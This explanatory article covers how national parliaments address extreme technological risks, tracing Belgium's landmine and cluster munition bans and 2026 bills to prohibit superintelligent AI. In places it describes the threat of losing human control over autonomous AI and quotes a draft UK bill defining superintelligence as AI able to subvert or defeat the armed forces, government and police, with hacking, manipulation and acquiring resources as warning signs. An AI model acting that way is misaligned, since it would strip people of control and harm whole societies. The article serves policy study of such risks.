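# National parliaments and the governance of extreme technological risks

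## What national parliaments can do about extreme risks

An extreme technological risk comes from a technology whose worst outcome would be irreversible, or catastrophic for a whole society or for humanity. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear case, and engineered pathogens are a more recent one. Since about 2023, governments have argued over whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, belongs in the same category. National parliaments can respond to such risks by passing laws, questioning ministers, approving public spending and, in many countries, approving treaties. Their record is uneven. Belgium's parliament outlawed cluster munitions before any treaty did, and a number of chambers have declared a climate emergency, but most parliaments have barely begun to address the worst risks from AI.

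### What makes a risk extreme

Most safety law grew out of accidents. When a toaster catches fire, the maker recalls the model and a regulator tightens the standard, so later toasters are safer. When a factory press crushes a worker's hand, an inspector investigates, and later presses have guards. This method is inexpensive and it works, but it depends on three conditions so ordinary that people rarely state them: each failure hurts few people relative to the size of the society, someone can withdraw the product and compensate the injured, and the society survives to apply what it learned.

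These conditions do not hold for extreme risks. No court or insurer could compensate for the losses of a nuclear war. Nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading, or a powerful AI model once its files are on thousands of private computers. Worst of all, the first full failure may leave no one able to apply the lesson.

These traits do not always occur together. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 did enormous damage and left land that people still cannot safely live on, yet reactor engineers learned from it. Losing the chance to learn troubles a legislature most, because legislatures usually act after harm, when there are victims to hear and a cause to name. Before the first failure, they must rely on theory, laboratory tests and near misses, and the experts who supply this evidence on AI disagree. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the UK House of Commons, Rough (2026)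 noted continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A parliament can therefore err by waiting for proof that comes too late, or by outlawing something harmless and never finding out that it was.

### Four functions

Textbooks usually give a parliament four functions: legislation, oversight, control of the budget and representation. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, applied all four to AI in a policy brief for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The summit dealt with the potential of increasingly powerful systems "to cause catastrophic impacts on society", as Read puts it in *Annex A* to the brief. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, keeps a running list, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), with examples of parliaments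 using these functions.

Parliaments can pass laws to address extreme risks. In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills on AI into a single law that, among other things, set up an AI safety research institute. WFD had already suggested that members consider going further, with licences for companies that build frontier AI and independent audits that include tests for dangerous capabilities. It conceded that some of these powers would be useful only in countries with an advanced AI industry, since a parliament cannot easily license a laboratory abroad. Members elsewhere can still revise the rules on liability and privacy, and check whether their government keeps to the international agreements it has joined.

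Oversight means questioning, investigating and holding to account the executive (the government of the day and its departments), and sometimes companies too. Much of it is done by select committees, small groups of legislators appointed to investigate a subject or department and report on it. For example, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI statute and a single regulator able to enforce it. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose. The committee can publish its conclusions and press ministers to act on them, but it cannot make them introduce the bill.

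Parliament controls the budget, so the executive needs its consent to tax and spend, and has to explain what it did with the money. In November 2024, according to the IPU, the Estimates Committee of Singapore's parliament reported on the year's budget after an inquiry into the national AI strategy, and recommended changes to the government's schemes for training AI workers. The next month, an Indian committee reviewing ministry spending asked for more investment in AI research. Both committees wanted the government to promote AI better or faster. WFD also had in mind that parliaments would check whether regulators and auditors have enough money to monitor the technology.

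Representation is the least tangible of the four. Members bring the concerns of the people who elected them into discussions that would otherwise involve only officials and companies. The Australian Senate's select committee on adopting AI, set up in March 2024, collected submissions from individuals about their own experience and held six public hearings before it reported that November. Its inquiry was also a form of oversight, and committee inquiries often serve both purposes.

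### Who commands the majority

How far a parliament can use these functions against the wishes of the executive depends a good deal on the constitution.

In a parliamentary system, the government comes out of parliament and stays in office only while it keeps the confidence of the chamber, usually the lower one where there are two. Ministers therefore normally command a majority, which lets them pass the bills they want, perhaps with changes, and block the ones they oppose. They often block bills without a vote, because in many parliaments they also control most of the timetable. Government bills can pass quickly. Japan's government submitted an AI bill in February 2025, both chambers had passed it by the end of May, and according to the IPU it was in force in early June. Backbenchers (members who hold no ministerial post) have the most influence inside the governing party, or when the government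 has no majority of its own and must bargain for each vote.

In a presidential system, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, and apart from impeachment, neither can remove the other over policy. The legislature can write and pass laws the president didn't ask for. The president can usually veto them, and in the United States overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Legislators therefore have more freedom to initiate laws than in a parliamentary system, but their bills can be blocked at more points. A committee of the US House of Representatives approved nine AI bills in September 2024, and none had reached a vote of the full House when the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) wrote its entry.

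American AI policy meanwhile relied on executive orders. President Biden issued one in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A president can issue such an order without Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. This is a serious weakness when a risk may last for decades, and it is one reason to want a statute, which only another statute can repeal.

Many countries fit neither description neatly. France has both a powerful elected president and a government that its National Assembly can bring down. In China the distinction matters little. Government agencies issued the country's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, without submitting them to the National People's Congress.

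### Bills, amendments and resolutions

News reports often say that a parliament has "acted" on a danger when a single member has submitted a text. Knowing what kind of text it is helps readers interpret such reports.

| Text | Who starts it | What it needs to pass | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bill | A minister | A majority in each chamber that must approve it, then usually the head of state's signature | Once in force, whoever it covers: people, companies or the executive |
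| Private member's bill | A legislator who is not a minister | The same votes and signature, plus debating time that the rules seldom guarantee | The same as a government bill, if it passes |
| Amendment | A legislator, a committee or a minister, while a bill is under debate | A majority for the change, and then the passage of the whole bill | Nobody by itself; it takes effect as part of the statute |
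| Resolution | Usually a legislator, a party group or a committee, by tabling a motion | As a rule, a majority in one chamber | Usually nobody |

The columns vary by country. Cabinet members have no seats in the US Congress, so every bill there is formally a member's bill, even if the White House drafted it.

Few private members' bills pass, but those that do have the full force of law. In the UK, a member of the House of Lords introduced one in the 2023–2024 session to create an independent AI Authority. It lapsed when parliament dissolved for the general election, and its sponsor had to reintroduce it in March 2025. Such bills are still worth introducing because they give ministers a detailed text, which they sometimes take over, and because one occasionally becomes law itself. Belgium's early laws against landmines and cluster munitions, for example, began with members of parliament.

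Amendments suit a member who could never get a whole bill onto the timetable, because they attach the change to a bill that the majority already wants. They can also remove provisions. In May 2025, a budget bill in the US House of Representatives included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on AI developers for ten years. Senators worried about regulatory blind spots, and the Senate removed the clause before passing the bill in early July. The clause's supporters had also attached it to a bill that the majority wanted, so either side of a debate can use this technique.

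Resolutions are the easiest measures for a parliament to pass and the easiest for a government to ignore. Most climate emergency declarations took this form. In June 2025, Kenya's National Assembly adopted a motion urging the government to draw up a framework for regulating AI, but the government was free not to do so. The Dutch House of Representatives used a resolution in February 2025 to request a progress report on how ministries register their high-risk AI, which was harder to ignore because it was a narrower demand. Even a defeated resolution can have an effect. Danish members failed to pass a proposal for a national language model, but the IPU credits the idea with influencing a group of businesses and organisations that formed to develop one. The table includes the word "usually" because there are exceptions, such as the joint resolution of the US Congress, which becomes law like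 a bill if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Who should set the limit

All this concerns what parliaments are able to do. The IPU also has an argument about what they ought to do. It put the case in its announcement of a webinar, *Extreme risks from AI*, organised with UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) among others. The announcement starts from what it calls a growing body of scientific and political opinion that some uses and capabilities of AI are too dangerous to permit at all. It names four areas of concern, which it takes from independent expert assessments:

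- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to the command and control of nuclear weapons
- help for non-experts in developing biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democratic processes
- the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

The limit of acceptable risk is, in the IPU's words, "a judgement about what a society is willing to accept", so elected representatives have to take part in setting it.

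An engineer can estimate how often a dam of a given design will fail, but the estimate does not settle how many failures people in the valley should accept for cheap electricity. Martin Chungong, writing as the IPU's Secretary General, argued more broadly in *AI is a question of power* that choices about AI involve trade-offs between innovation and safety and between profit and the public interest. He said a democracy should debate these trade-offs openly instead of leaving them to voluntary pledges. WFD had warned in 2023 that leaving safety measures to the industry risked "ceding democratic sovereignty".

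Facts and values are harder to separate for frontier AI, however, than for dams. Engineers have seen many dams fail, but the probabilities for frontier AI are in dispute, so members who vote for a limit are also taking sides on a factual question on which they have no special competence. The argument also does not show that parliament, rather than an accountable minister or an expert regulator, should fix the details. Legislatures routinely delegate that job for medicines and nuclear reactors. The most natural reading is that parliament decides what is intolerable, gives a regulator the power to turn that into tests and thresholds, and then checks the regulator's work.

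These risks also cross borders. If the country that hosts a laboratory accepts a certain chance of disaster, people who have no vote there bear part of it. The IPU's announcement cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its supporters launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They want governments to make a binding international agreement on red lines, meaning uses or capabilities that states should prohibit whatever their benefits. The IPU believes parliaments can help build agreement on these prohibitions across political and regional divides. An agreement would help protect people outside the countries that host the laboratories, but only if those countries join.

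The IPU has also published an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence: The role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks*. The IPU's overview page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes the brief as a set of practical steps lawmakers can take to strengthen democratic accountability and international cooperation and to support public safety. The page also lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks of AI, which is unusually blunt for a body that represents parliaments from across the political spectrum.

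### How much parliaments have done about it

The IPU's list of parliamentary action on AI covered 68 countries in its update of 25 May 2026, a little over a third of the 189 that the IPU counts as having a national parliament. The bar for inclusion is low. The list includes laws, such as South Korea's and Japan's, but also a talk with an American expert that New Zealand's friendship group for North America held in September 2024.

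Very little of this activity concerns extreme risks. No entry, from Algeria to Uzbekistan, mentions catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over AI. More than twenty entries mention deepfakes, which are images, video or sound faked with AI. The other common subjects are children's safety online, privacy, jobs and the use of AI in government offices.

The coverage of the IPU's four areas is uneven. Manipulation gets considerable attention. Latvia made it a crime to use deepfakes to influence elections, and Singapore passed a law against them for election periods. However, these laws deal with individual fakes and do little about the large-scale persuasion that concerns the IPU. Cyber threats are mentioned a few times. For example, Spain's joint committee on national security decided to report on dangers in cyberspace in the era of AI and quantum computing. Biological and chemical weapons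 are not mentioned. The closest thing to a concern about control comes from a September 2025 discussion in Ecuador, where participants stressed that AI should not function as an autonomous power. Artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work, appears in the US entry, where an advisory commission urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build it.

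The IPU's joint statements show a similar gap. Chungong reports that more than 200 participants at a conference on responsible AI in Malaysia in November 2025 called for agreed red lines. The conference adopted the Kuala Lumpur Declaration, which contains 13 recommendations to parliaments (IPU, 2026). In its own report, the IPU (2025) highlighted recommendations that parliaments assess their readiness for AI, counter misinformation, support public education, review data protection and cybersecurity laws, and look into bias. The declaration's passage on risks lists damage to trust in elections, inequality, climate change and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. On 7 October 2026, UNDP published a guidance note, *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, on the main concerns parliaments report, how they have begun to act and what support they need. Its summary also presents the stakes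 as the public interest versus deeper inequality.

The list probably understates what legislators are doing now. The IPU updates it country by country, and some entries are old. The latest dated item for the United States is from August 2025, and the US entry omits the FRONTIER Act, a bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI. The IPU had announced one of the bill's co-sponsors, US Representative Lori Trahan, as a speaker for its webinar on extreme risks.

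## Weapons bans that began in parliament

Legislators sometimes act on a dangerous technology before their government does. The best-known examples are from Belgium, whose parliament banned anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006. Senators wrote both bills, and both bans passed before any treaty required them. A treaty against each weapon followed within a few years. Neither weapon could destroy a whole society, so these cases offer little guidance on how to judge an extreme risk, but they do show what a small country's parliament can set in motion by banning something first, and the limits of its influence.

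### Nine senators and the landmine

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or civilian, steps on it or comes near, even years after the war. On 10 March 1994, nine Belgian senators, including socialists, greens, liberals and Christian democrats, tabled a bill against these weapons. Belgium was about to ratify the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts the use of mines. The bill's lead sponsors, Lallemand and Dardenne (1994), doubted in *Proposition de loi relative aux mines anti-personnel* that the treaty would achieve much, because nobody could effectively monitor the countries that laid mines or force them to comply. They wanted Belgium to stop making, importing and exporting mines, and hoped that other members of the treaty would take up the idea at its 1995 review conference.

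The bill had only two articles, both amending a weapons law of 1933. The first removed mines from the exemptions that still let people make and sell certain prohibited weapons. Under another law, this automatically stopped imports, exports and transit too. The 1933 law did not apply to weapons that the state ordered for itself, so the second article barred the army from using or acquiring mines for five years, and the government could renew the bar for another five. Specialists could still handle mines to learn how to clear them.

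The senators defined a mine by what sets it off. The ban covered any device placed on, under or near a surface and designed or adapted to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. A manufacturer that adjusted a mine's trigger to a person's weight could not escape the law by calling it an anti-tank mine. The sponsors also meant the ban to cover small bombs deliberately set to lie on the ground instead of exploding on landing.

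Ten years after the ban became law, Van der Maelen (2006), a Flemish socialist member of the lower house, described its results in *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*. He said that Belgium had first destroyed its own stock, and that its foreign minister, Erik Derycke, had then helped bring about the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which about two thirds of the world's countries had since ratified. Van der Maelen was arguing for a further ban and had reason to give Belgium a large role, although Canada had convened the Ottawa negotiations.

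### The cluster munition bill

The next ban concerned cluster munitions. These are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and can go off later, as mines do. Van der Maelen told his colleagues that NATO put the failure rate at 5 to 10%, while humanitarian organisations put it as high as 30%.

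Philippe Mahoux, a French-speaking socialist, introduced the bill in the Senate. The foreign affairs committee approved it on 5 July 2005, according to Expatica's *Belgian news in brief, 6 July 2005* (2005). The full Senate passed it unanimously two days later (Mampaey, *Les armes à sous-munitions ne sont pas un enjeu économique*, 2005).

The Chamber of Representatives, the lower house, took longer. Its defence committee met four times between November 2005 and February 2006, and on 19 December it heard three witnesses. One of them, Kevin Bryant, a former British army bomb-disposal technician, spoke for the charity Handicap International. He described three brothers who had found a metal ball near their home and tried to open it. One of them threw it against a rock twice, and the second time it killed him. Israeli aircraft had bombed the village 24 years earlier. Bryant also reported that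 203,260 people had signed his organisation's petition, nearly twice as many as in June.

The next witness, Paul Huynen, ran the foreign ministry's disarmament section. In his opening testimony he took no position on the bill and described the negotiations under the CCW, where every decision needs consensus. Four years of talks on anti-vehicle mines had just failed, although their sponsors, including Belgium, wanted only restrictions. Russia and China refused even to discuss restricting submunitions. Of some 100 member states, only the Holy See had called for a moratorium, and the EU's members were asking for more reliable bomblets and more careful use. Cluster munitions could not become a separate subject of debate before 2007. Huynen's account probably helped the bill. Van der Maelen planned to ban production at home and then ask for a treaty, and the alternative was to wait for a forum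 in which any member could block progress.

The arms industry sent the director of its trade association, the Belgian Security and Defence Industry (BSDI). He did not oppose the bill in principle but was concerned about one company, Forges de Zeebrugge, which was developing a 70 mm rocket with eight bomblets for a German attack helicopter. Each bomblet had one fuse that worked on impact and a second, independent fuse that destroyed the bomblet 35 seconds after release. The company promised 99% reliability with both. The German programme accounted for 40% of its turnover for at least four years, and the company supported more than 250 jobs directly and indirectly. The director warned that if Belgium stopped production, a neighbouring country would take it over at once.

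BSDI therefore asked for an exemption for munitions with fewer than ten bomblets, if they had guidance and a self-destruct mechanism that worked 99% of the time. The director argued that this would barely change the law, because only 5 of the 150 types on Handicap International's list had so few bomblets. Van der Maelen answered that an army could fire ten bombs with ten bomblets each instead of one bomb with a hundred. He also thought a 1% failure rate was too high, since he said two million bomblets had fallen on Iraq, and 1% of those would have left 20,000 on the ground. Mampaey, an arms researcher at the Brussels institute GRIP, had already argued that the weapons were of no economic importance to Wallonia. *Armes à sous-munitions* (Mampaey, 2006) challenged the claim that the company's innovations justified a less strict law.

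The army had less to lose from a ban. Muriel Gerkens, a Green member, said the hearings had shown that it no longer used cluster munitions and had begun destroying its stocks. This was true but incomplete. Belgium had disposed of 765 cluster bombs in 2005, but it still had 115,210 artillery shells containing more than ten million bomblets, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a country profile by researchers who work with the campaign against these weapons.

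### Eleven votes to five

The committee argued mostly about the bill's definition. Mahoux's bill covered any munition that separates from a parent munition to function, including every charge designed to explode after ejection, regardless of reliability. *Amendements* (Monfils, Bacquelaine and Denis, 2005) proposed to exempt bomblets that could destroy or neutralise themselves. The proposal mattered because Philippe Monfils chaired the committee. Luc Sevenhans, of the far-right Vlaams Belang, tabled almost exactly the exemption BSDI had requested. The committee rejected his amendment by 11 votes to 5, and Monfils withdrew his own.

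Two Flemish liberals, Ingrid Meeus and Stef Goris, pointed out that flares and smoke charges also separate from a parent munition, so a broad reading of the text would ban equipment that protects soldiers. Van der Maelen assured them that the definition covered only things that explode, and they withdrew their amendment. Theo Kelchtermans, a Christian democrat, objected that one member's reading of a law is not necessarily the legislature's. He was right, but the supporters did not fix the wording because any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate. The committee passed it unchanged, again by 11 to 5.

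The full Chamber adopted the bill on 16 February 2006, by what JURIST's *Belgium first country to ban cluster bombs* (2006) called "a sound majority", and sent it directly to the king for signature. By 22 March the committee was examining a second bill, co-written by Goris, because members still feared that the first one covered flares and smoke. Supporters had passed the first bill faster by leaving that ambiguity unresolved.

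Belgium's ban on cluster munitions took effect on 9 June 2006 and gave the government three years to destroy the remaining stock. In December 2009, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2009), an international alliance of campaign groups, noted that Belgium had finished transporting the weapons for destruction, but the law had required their destruction by June. A contractor in Italy destroyed the last of them in August 2010, fourteen months late.

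In March 2007 Parliament also prohibited anyone from financing the manufacture, use or possession of anti-personnel mines and submunitions. JURIST (2007) reported that the law stopped banks from lending to cluster bomb makers or owning their shares. Two large Belgian banks, KBC and Fortis, had already ended such investments. The Nation's *Cluster Bombs and New Nukes* added that the government was to publish a list of the manufacturers. A finance ban suits a small country because its banks may invest in factories that its criminal law cannot reach.

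### Did the Belgian law cause the treaty?

In May 2008, two years after the Belgian ban, governments meeting in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The IPU's 2024 article *Autonomous weapons* credits both Belgian bans with helping "to build momentum for wider global prohibitions". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has made a similar claim about international networks of legislators, in remarks included in *Assuring our Common Future* (Ware, 2020), a handbook for parliamentarians. There is some direct evidence of influence from France, where Blum, in *Question écrite n° 79531*, called the Belgian Senate's vote a decisive first step and asked the French foreign minister where France stood.

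The order of events nevertheless weakens the case for Belgium. In December 2005, two months before the Chamber voted, Bryant told the committee that Norway's government had already announced it was working towards an international ban. Norway had also excluded cluster munition manufacturers from its petroleum fund. The European Parliament had called for an immediate moratorium, and 161 non-governmental organisations had been campaigning together for more than two years. The Belgian bill and the Norwegian policy look like two results of the same campaign.

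During the war in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, Israel dropped about four million bomblets on the country, and the UN estimated that up to 40% failed to explode. That November, the CCW's review conference again could not agree to negotiate a ban, and the Norwegian government invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW. A 2006 European Parliament resolution, summarised by Parltrack, also called for a worldwide ban modelled on the landmine treaty. In February 2007, 46 countries met in Oslo and pledged to conclude a treaty by the following year. The choice of forum was decisive because Russia and China, which could have blocked a text under the CCW, had no veto over talks they did not attend. Belgium took part throughout and hosted a regional conference in October 2007.

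Bans in other parliaments differed from the Belgian text. Austria passed a national ban in December 2007. Swiss legislators chose to ban only "unreliable" cluster munitions, which would have let the country keep its arsenal largely intact, according to Swissinfo's *Partial ban on cluster bombs draws fire*. Luxembourg's 2008 bill covered financing, as the Belgian laws did, and the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Avis de la Chambre de Commerce* (2008) that this exceeded what the new treaty required.

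Barely a year after banning cluster munitions, Belgium's parliament used the same method against another weapon. On 22 March 2007 it unanimously banned ammunition and armour containing depleted uranium, a dense metal left over from enriching nuclear fuel. The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium celebrated another world first and noted that the deputies had relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious danger can justify action before proof is complete. No treaty against depleted uranium has followed. No government convened talks on it as Norway had on cluster munitions, and there was no equivalent of the recent war that had left unexploded bomblets in people's fields.

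The Belgian law preceded the treaty but probably contributed to it only in a limited way, by showing that a NATO member with an arms industry could accept a ban that made no exception for reliable bomblets. The treaty's negotiators were somewhat more accommodating. They exempted munitions with fewer than ten bomblets, as BSDI had wanted, but only if each bomblet weighs over four kilograms, engages a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. A 70 mm rocket could hardly carry eight bomblets that meet these conditions.

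### The convention's record

The convention entered into force on 1 August 2010, six months after the thirtieth ratification. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions. States bound by the treaty must destroy their stocks within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten, and assist victims (Cluster Munition Coalition, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025).

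By September 2026 the treaty had 112 states parties, and another 12 countries had signed but not ratified it. According to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), 42 states parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions and 179 million bomblets. Researchers have not confirmed any use by a state party since it joined. These are large achievements for a treaty with no military enforcement, although states that already had doubts about the weapon were also the most likely to join.

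Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) lists five countries outside the treaty that used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Eighteen countries, none of them members, still make the weapons or reserve the right to. Researchers found evidence of recent production in China, India, Israel and South Korea, and in two EU countries, Poland and Romania. The United States and Türkiye, also non-members, have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Lithuania has become the first state to leave the treaty.

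Mines Action Canada reported at least 1,063 deaths and injuries from cluster munitions for 2025, one of the worst years on record. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and leftover bomblets caused the other 117. At least 927 of the 1,063 were in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025) had earlier reported that annual casualties were well below their level when states adopted the convention. The war in Ukraine, between two states that are not members of the convention, undid much of that improvement.

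More states support the treaty diplomatically than have joined it. In the latest UN vote on a resolution supporting the treaty, 131 states voted in favour, 2 voted against and 41 abstained, according to background information from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). Twenty states that have not joined have voted in favour every year since 2021. These votes do not oblige them to do anything, but they suggest that cluster munitions have become harder to defend in public.

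### What allies will tolerate

Belgium's bans never forced it to choose between its principles and its main ally, the United States, though the depleted uranium law nearly did. Deputies deleted the word "weapon" at the last minute so that the ban could not cover the American nuclear bombs at the Kleine Brogel air base. The cluster munition law raised a similar question about NATO convoys. When asked in 2011 about military goods crossing the country, the finance minister said that Belgium's weapons prohibitions applied to Belgian forces, not to allied ones. He added that customs officers did not always know what the transports contained. According to a leaked American cable from 2008, a Belgian official had said his country could accept an ally's use of cluster munitions during a joint mission, but the government said publicly that Belgium would not assist such use.

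In June 1984 Richard Prebble, an opposition Labour member of New Zealand's parliament, introduced a private member's bill to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country. The governing National Party had a very thin majority, and one of its members, Marilyn Waring, supported the bill. The bill failed narrowly, but Waring would no longer guarantee the government her vote on nuclear questions. Prime Minister Robert Muldoon then called a snap election for July, which he lost to Labour.

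The new government turned away an American destroyer in early 1985 because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. In 1986 the United States suspended its security commitments to New Zealand under ANZUS, their defence pact with Australia. Parliament still wrote the policy into law with the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987, which bars nuclear-powered ships and lets the prime minister admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear explosives.

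Prebble's bill was defeated, but it contributed to a change of government that produced the statute. The case is less encouraging for countries that hope their own bans will lead others to follow. The United States kept its ships nuclear-capable and continued to refuse to say what they carried, and New Zealand lost an ally's protection. A country that depends more heavily on a powerful ally would find that loss much harder to accept.

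### Autonomous weapons

Christophe Lacroix, a Belgian member of parliament, has tried the Belgian method again. He told the IPU in 2023 that he had co-signed a bill for a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Lacroix thinks unilateral action can set a norm, but he expects real progress to come from legally binding international agreements.

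Diplomats have discussed such weapons under the CCW since 2013 without agreeing on rules, partly because they cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Lacroix suspects that this is often deliberate. He said that states that want the weapons find ways to delay, and that searching for a common definition is "not the right way forward". A diplomatic campaign can proceed for a while without a definition, but a criminal law needs one. Mahoux's bill applied to a physical feature that an inspector could find by opening a shell, whereas autonomy depends largely on software. A drone that needs an operator's approval for each strike may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval.

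Lacroix was also one of the two legislators who prepared an IPU resolution on the subject. The IPU's assembly, attended by members of parliament from more than 140 countries, approved it in Geneva in March 2024, although some delegations opposed it or expressed reservations. The resolution urges parliaments to ban fully autonomous weapons that violate international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the means of war, to regulate the others, and to press their governments to negotiate. This is much weaker than the Belgian bill. Armies are already forbidden to use any weapon in violation of humanitarian law, so the proposed ban adds little unless parliaments also specify which systems cannot comply.

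The UN Secretary-General has asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of one and is due to report to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. The CCW still works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Twenty years earlier, a review conference of the same convention failed to reach an agreement on cluster munitions, and Norway's government responded by inviting willing states to Oslo. Governments could do the same for autonomous weapons, but they would have to accept that the main military powers might stay away, as most of them did in 2008.

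### Which of the conditions AI meets

Mines and cluster munitions had visible victims. Bryant could describe a dead boy to the committee and name the type of bomblet that had probably killed him. Autonomous weapons are already harder to discuss this way, because the survivors of a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Frontier AI has not caused a catastrophe, so there are no victims to call as witnesses to its extreme risks. The depleted uranium law shows that members will sometimes vote to ban a weapon purely as a precaution. It also suggests that other countries are less likely to follow when the harm is disputed.

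Both Belgian laws covered weapons that people could identify, though drafting the cluster bomb ban still caused trouble, as the dispute over flares showed. Frontier AI is harder to identify. Legislators can choose something measurable, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, but that is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is, and it can quickly become outdated as developers learn to train more capable models with less computing power. Bills to prohibit superintelligence have to define something that nobody has yet built.

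Belgium also had little industry to lose. BSDI put the whole munitions business at about €100 million a year and 1,500 jobs, and only one company had a cluster munition programme at stake. Most countries would lose even less by banning frontier AI development, because they have no company capable of it, but their bans would then apply to almost nobody. The countries that host the leading laboratories, chiefly the United States and China, have invested far more money and national ambition in AI than Belgium ever did in rockets. Cluster munitions also had no civilian use, and the Belgian army had already stopped using them. But voters and businesses use AI every day, so a ban on the most capable systems would deprive them of future products they may want.

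Partial success is also worth less against an extreme risk. Every country that destroys its cluster bombs removes some bomblets from future battlefields, so a treaty with 112 states parties can prevent many deaths even while Russia and the United States stay outside. If one laboratory could cause an irreversible disaster, safety would depend on the few countries that have such a laboratory. None of the eighteen countries that still make cluster munitions, or keep the option to, has joined the cluster munition treaty.

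## Bills to prohibit superintelligent AI or shut systems down

In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As in Belgium, individual members acted without waiting for their governments. Neither bill is likely to become law soon, but the campaigners behind the British one published a complete draft with offences, inspectors and penalties, which shows what such a ban would involve in practice.

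### The Lords debate of January 2026

A question in the House of Lords preceded the British bill. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government whether it planned to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He began by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). ControlAI is a non-profit that briefs legislators on what it considers a risk of human extinction from superintelligence.

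In a transcript published by Westminster Brief, one speaker compared the proposal to arms control and noted that over 98% of countries had ratified treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The speaker also cited a precedent that Baroness Harding had raised earlier that week. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the ethics of human fertilisation and embryology. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory, which Parliament made law in 1990. Scientists did not come close to the limit until 2016.

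The Warnock rule shows that a parliament can set a limit well before science reaches it. However, applying its 14-day limit only requires counting days, and there is no comparable unit for measuring superintelligence.

Ministers did not take up the idea. When peers raised superintelligence at question time that week, the minister declined to speculate about future legislation (Westminster Brief). In July another minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill, and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models (Westminster Brief).

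### Defining superintelligence by its effects

Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative member for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full draft is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The version Sobel introduced may differ in places, but Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes a definition from it that is almost identical to the draft's.

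Under that definition, which does not mention intelligence, an AI system is a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat certain human authorities in their work. The authorities listed in the draft are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

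Defining the ban by what a system can do avoids a long argument about how to measure intelligence and addresses what the bill's supporters fear. A program could beat every human at mathematics without threatening anyone, but the ban would apply to one that could disable an army's communications, even if it were obedient and mediocre at most things.

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a company could build the superintelligence the law was meant to prevent before discovering its capabilities. The draft's key terms are also open to interpretation. Even ordinary burglars circumvent the police, so the scope of the ban depends almost entirely on what counts as "serious damage", which the draft does not define. A British military system might fall under the ban if it could defeat British forces after a malfunction, and the Ministry of Defence would have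 no exemption, because the ban binds the Crown.

### Control of precursors

Because a superintelligence is hard to recognise in advance, much of the draft deals with earlier stages, which it calls precursors. One of these is computing power. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, and each would have to record who its customers were, how much they used and, as far as it knew, for what purpose. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The draft does not limit how much computing power anyone may use.

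It also identifies four skills as signs that an AI system is getting close to superintelligence:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without a person meaningfully directing the important steps. The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions to stop developers from making "material" improvements in these skills, meaning increases that a qualified expert would consider meaningful. For instance, developers might have to filter hacking manuals out of the training data. Before prescribing any precautions, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threat each one addressed and why they went no further than necessary.

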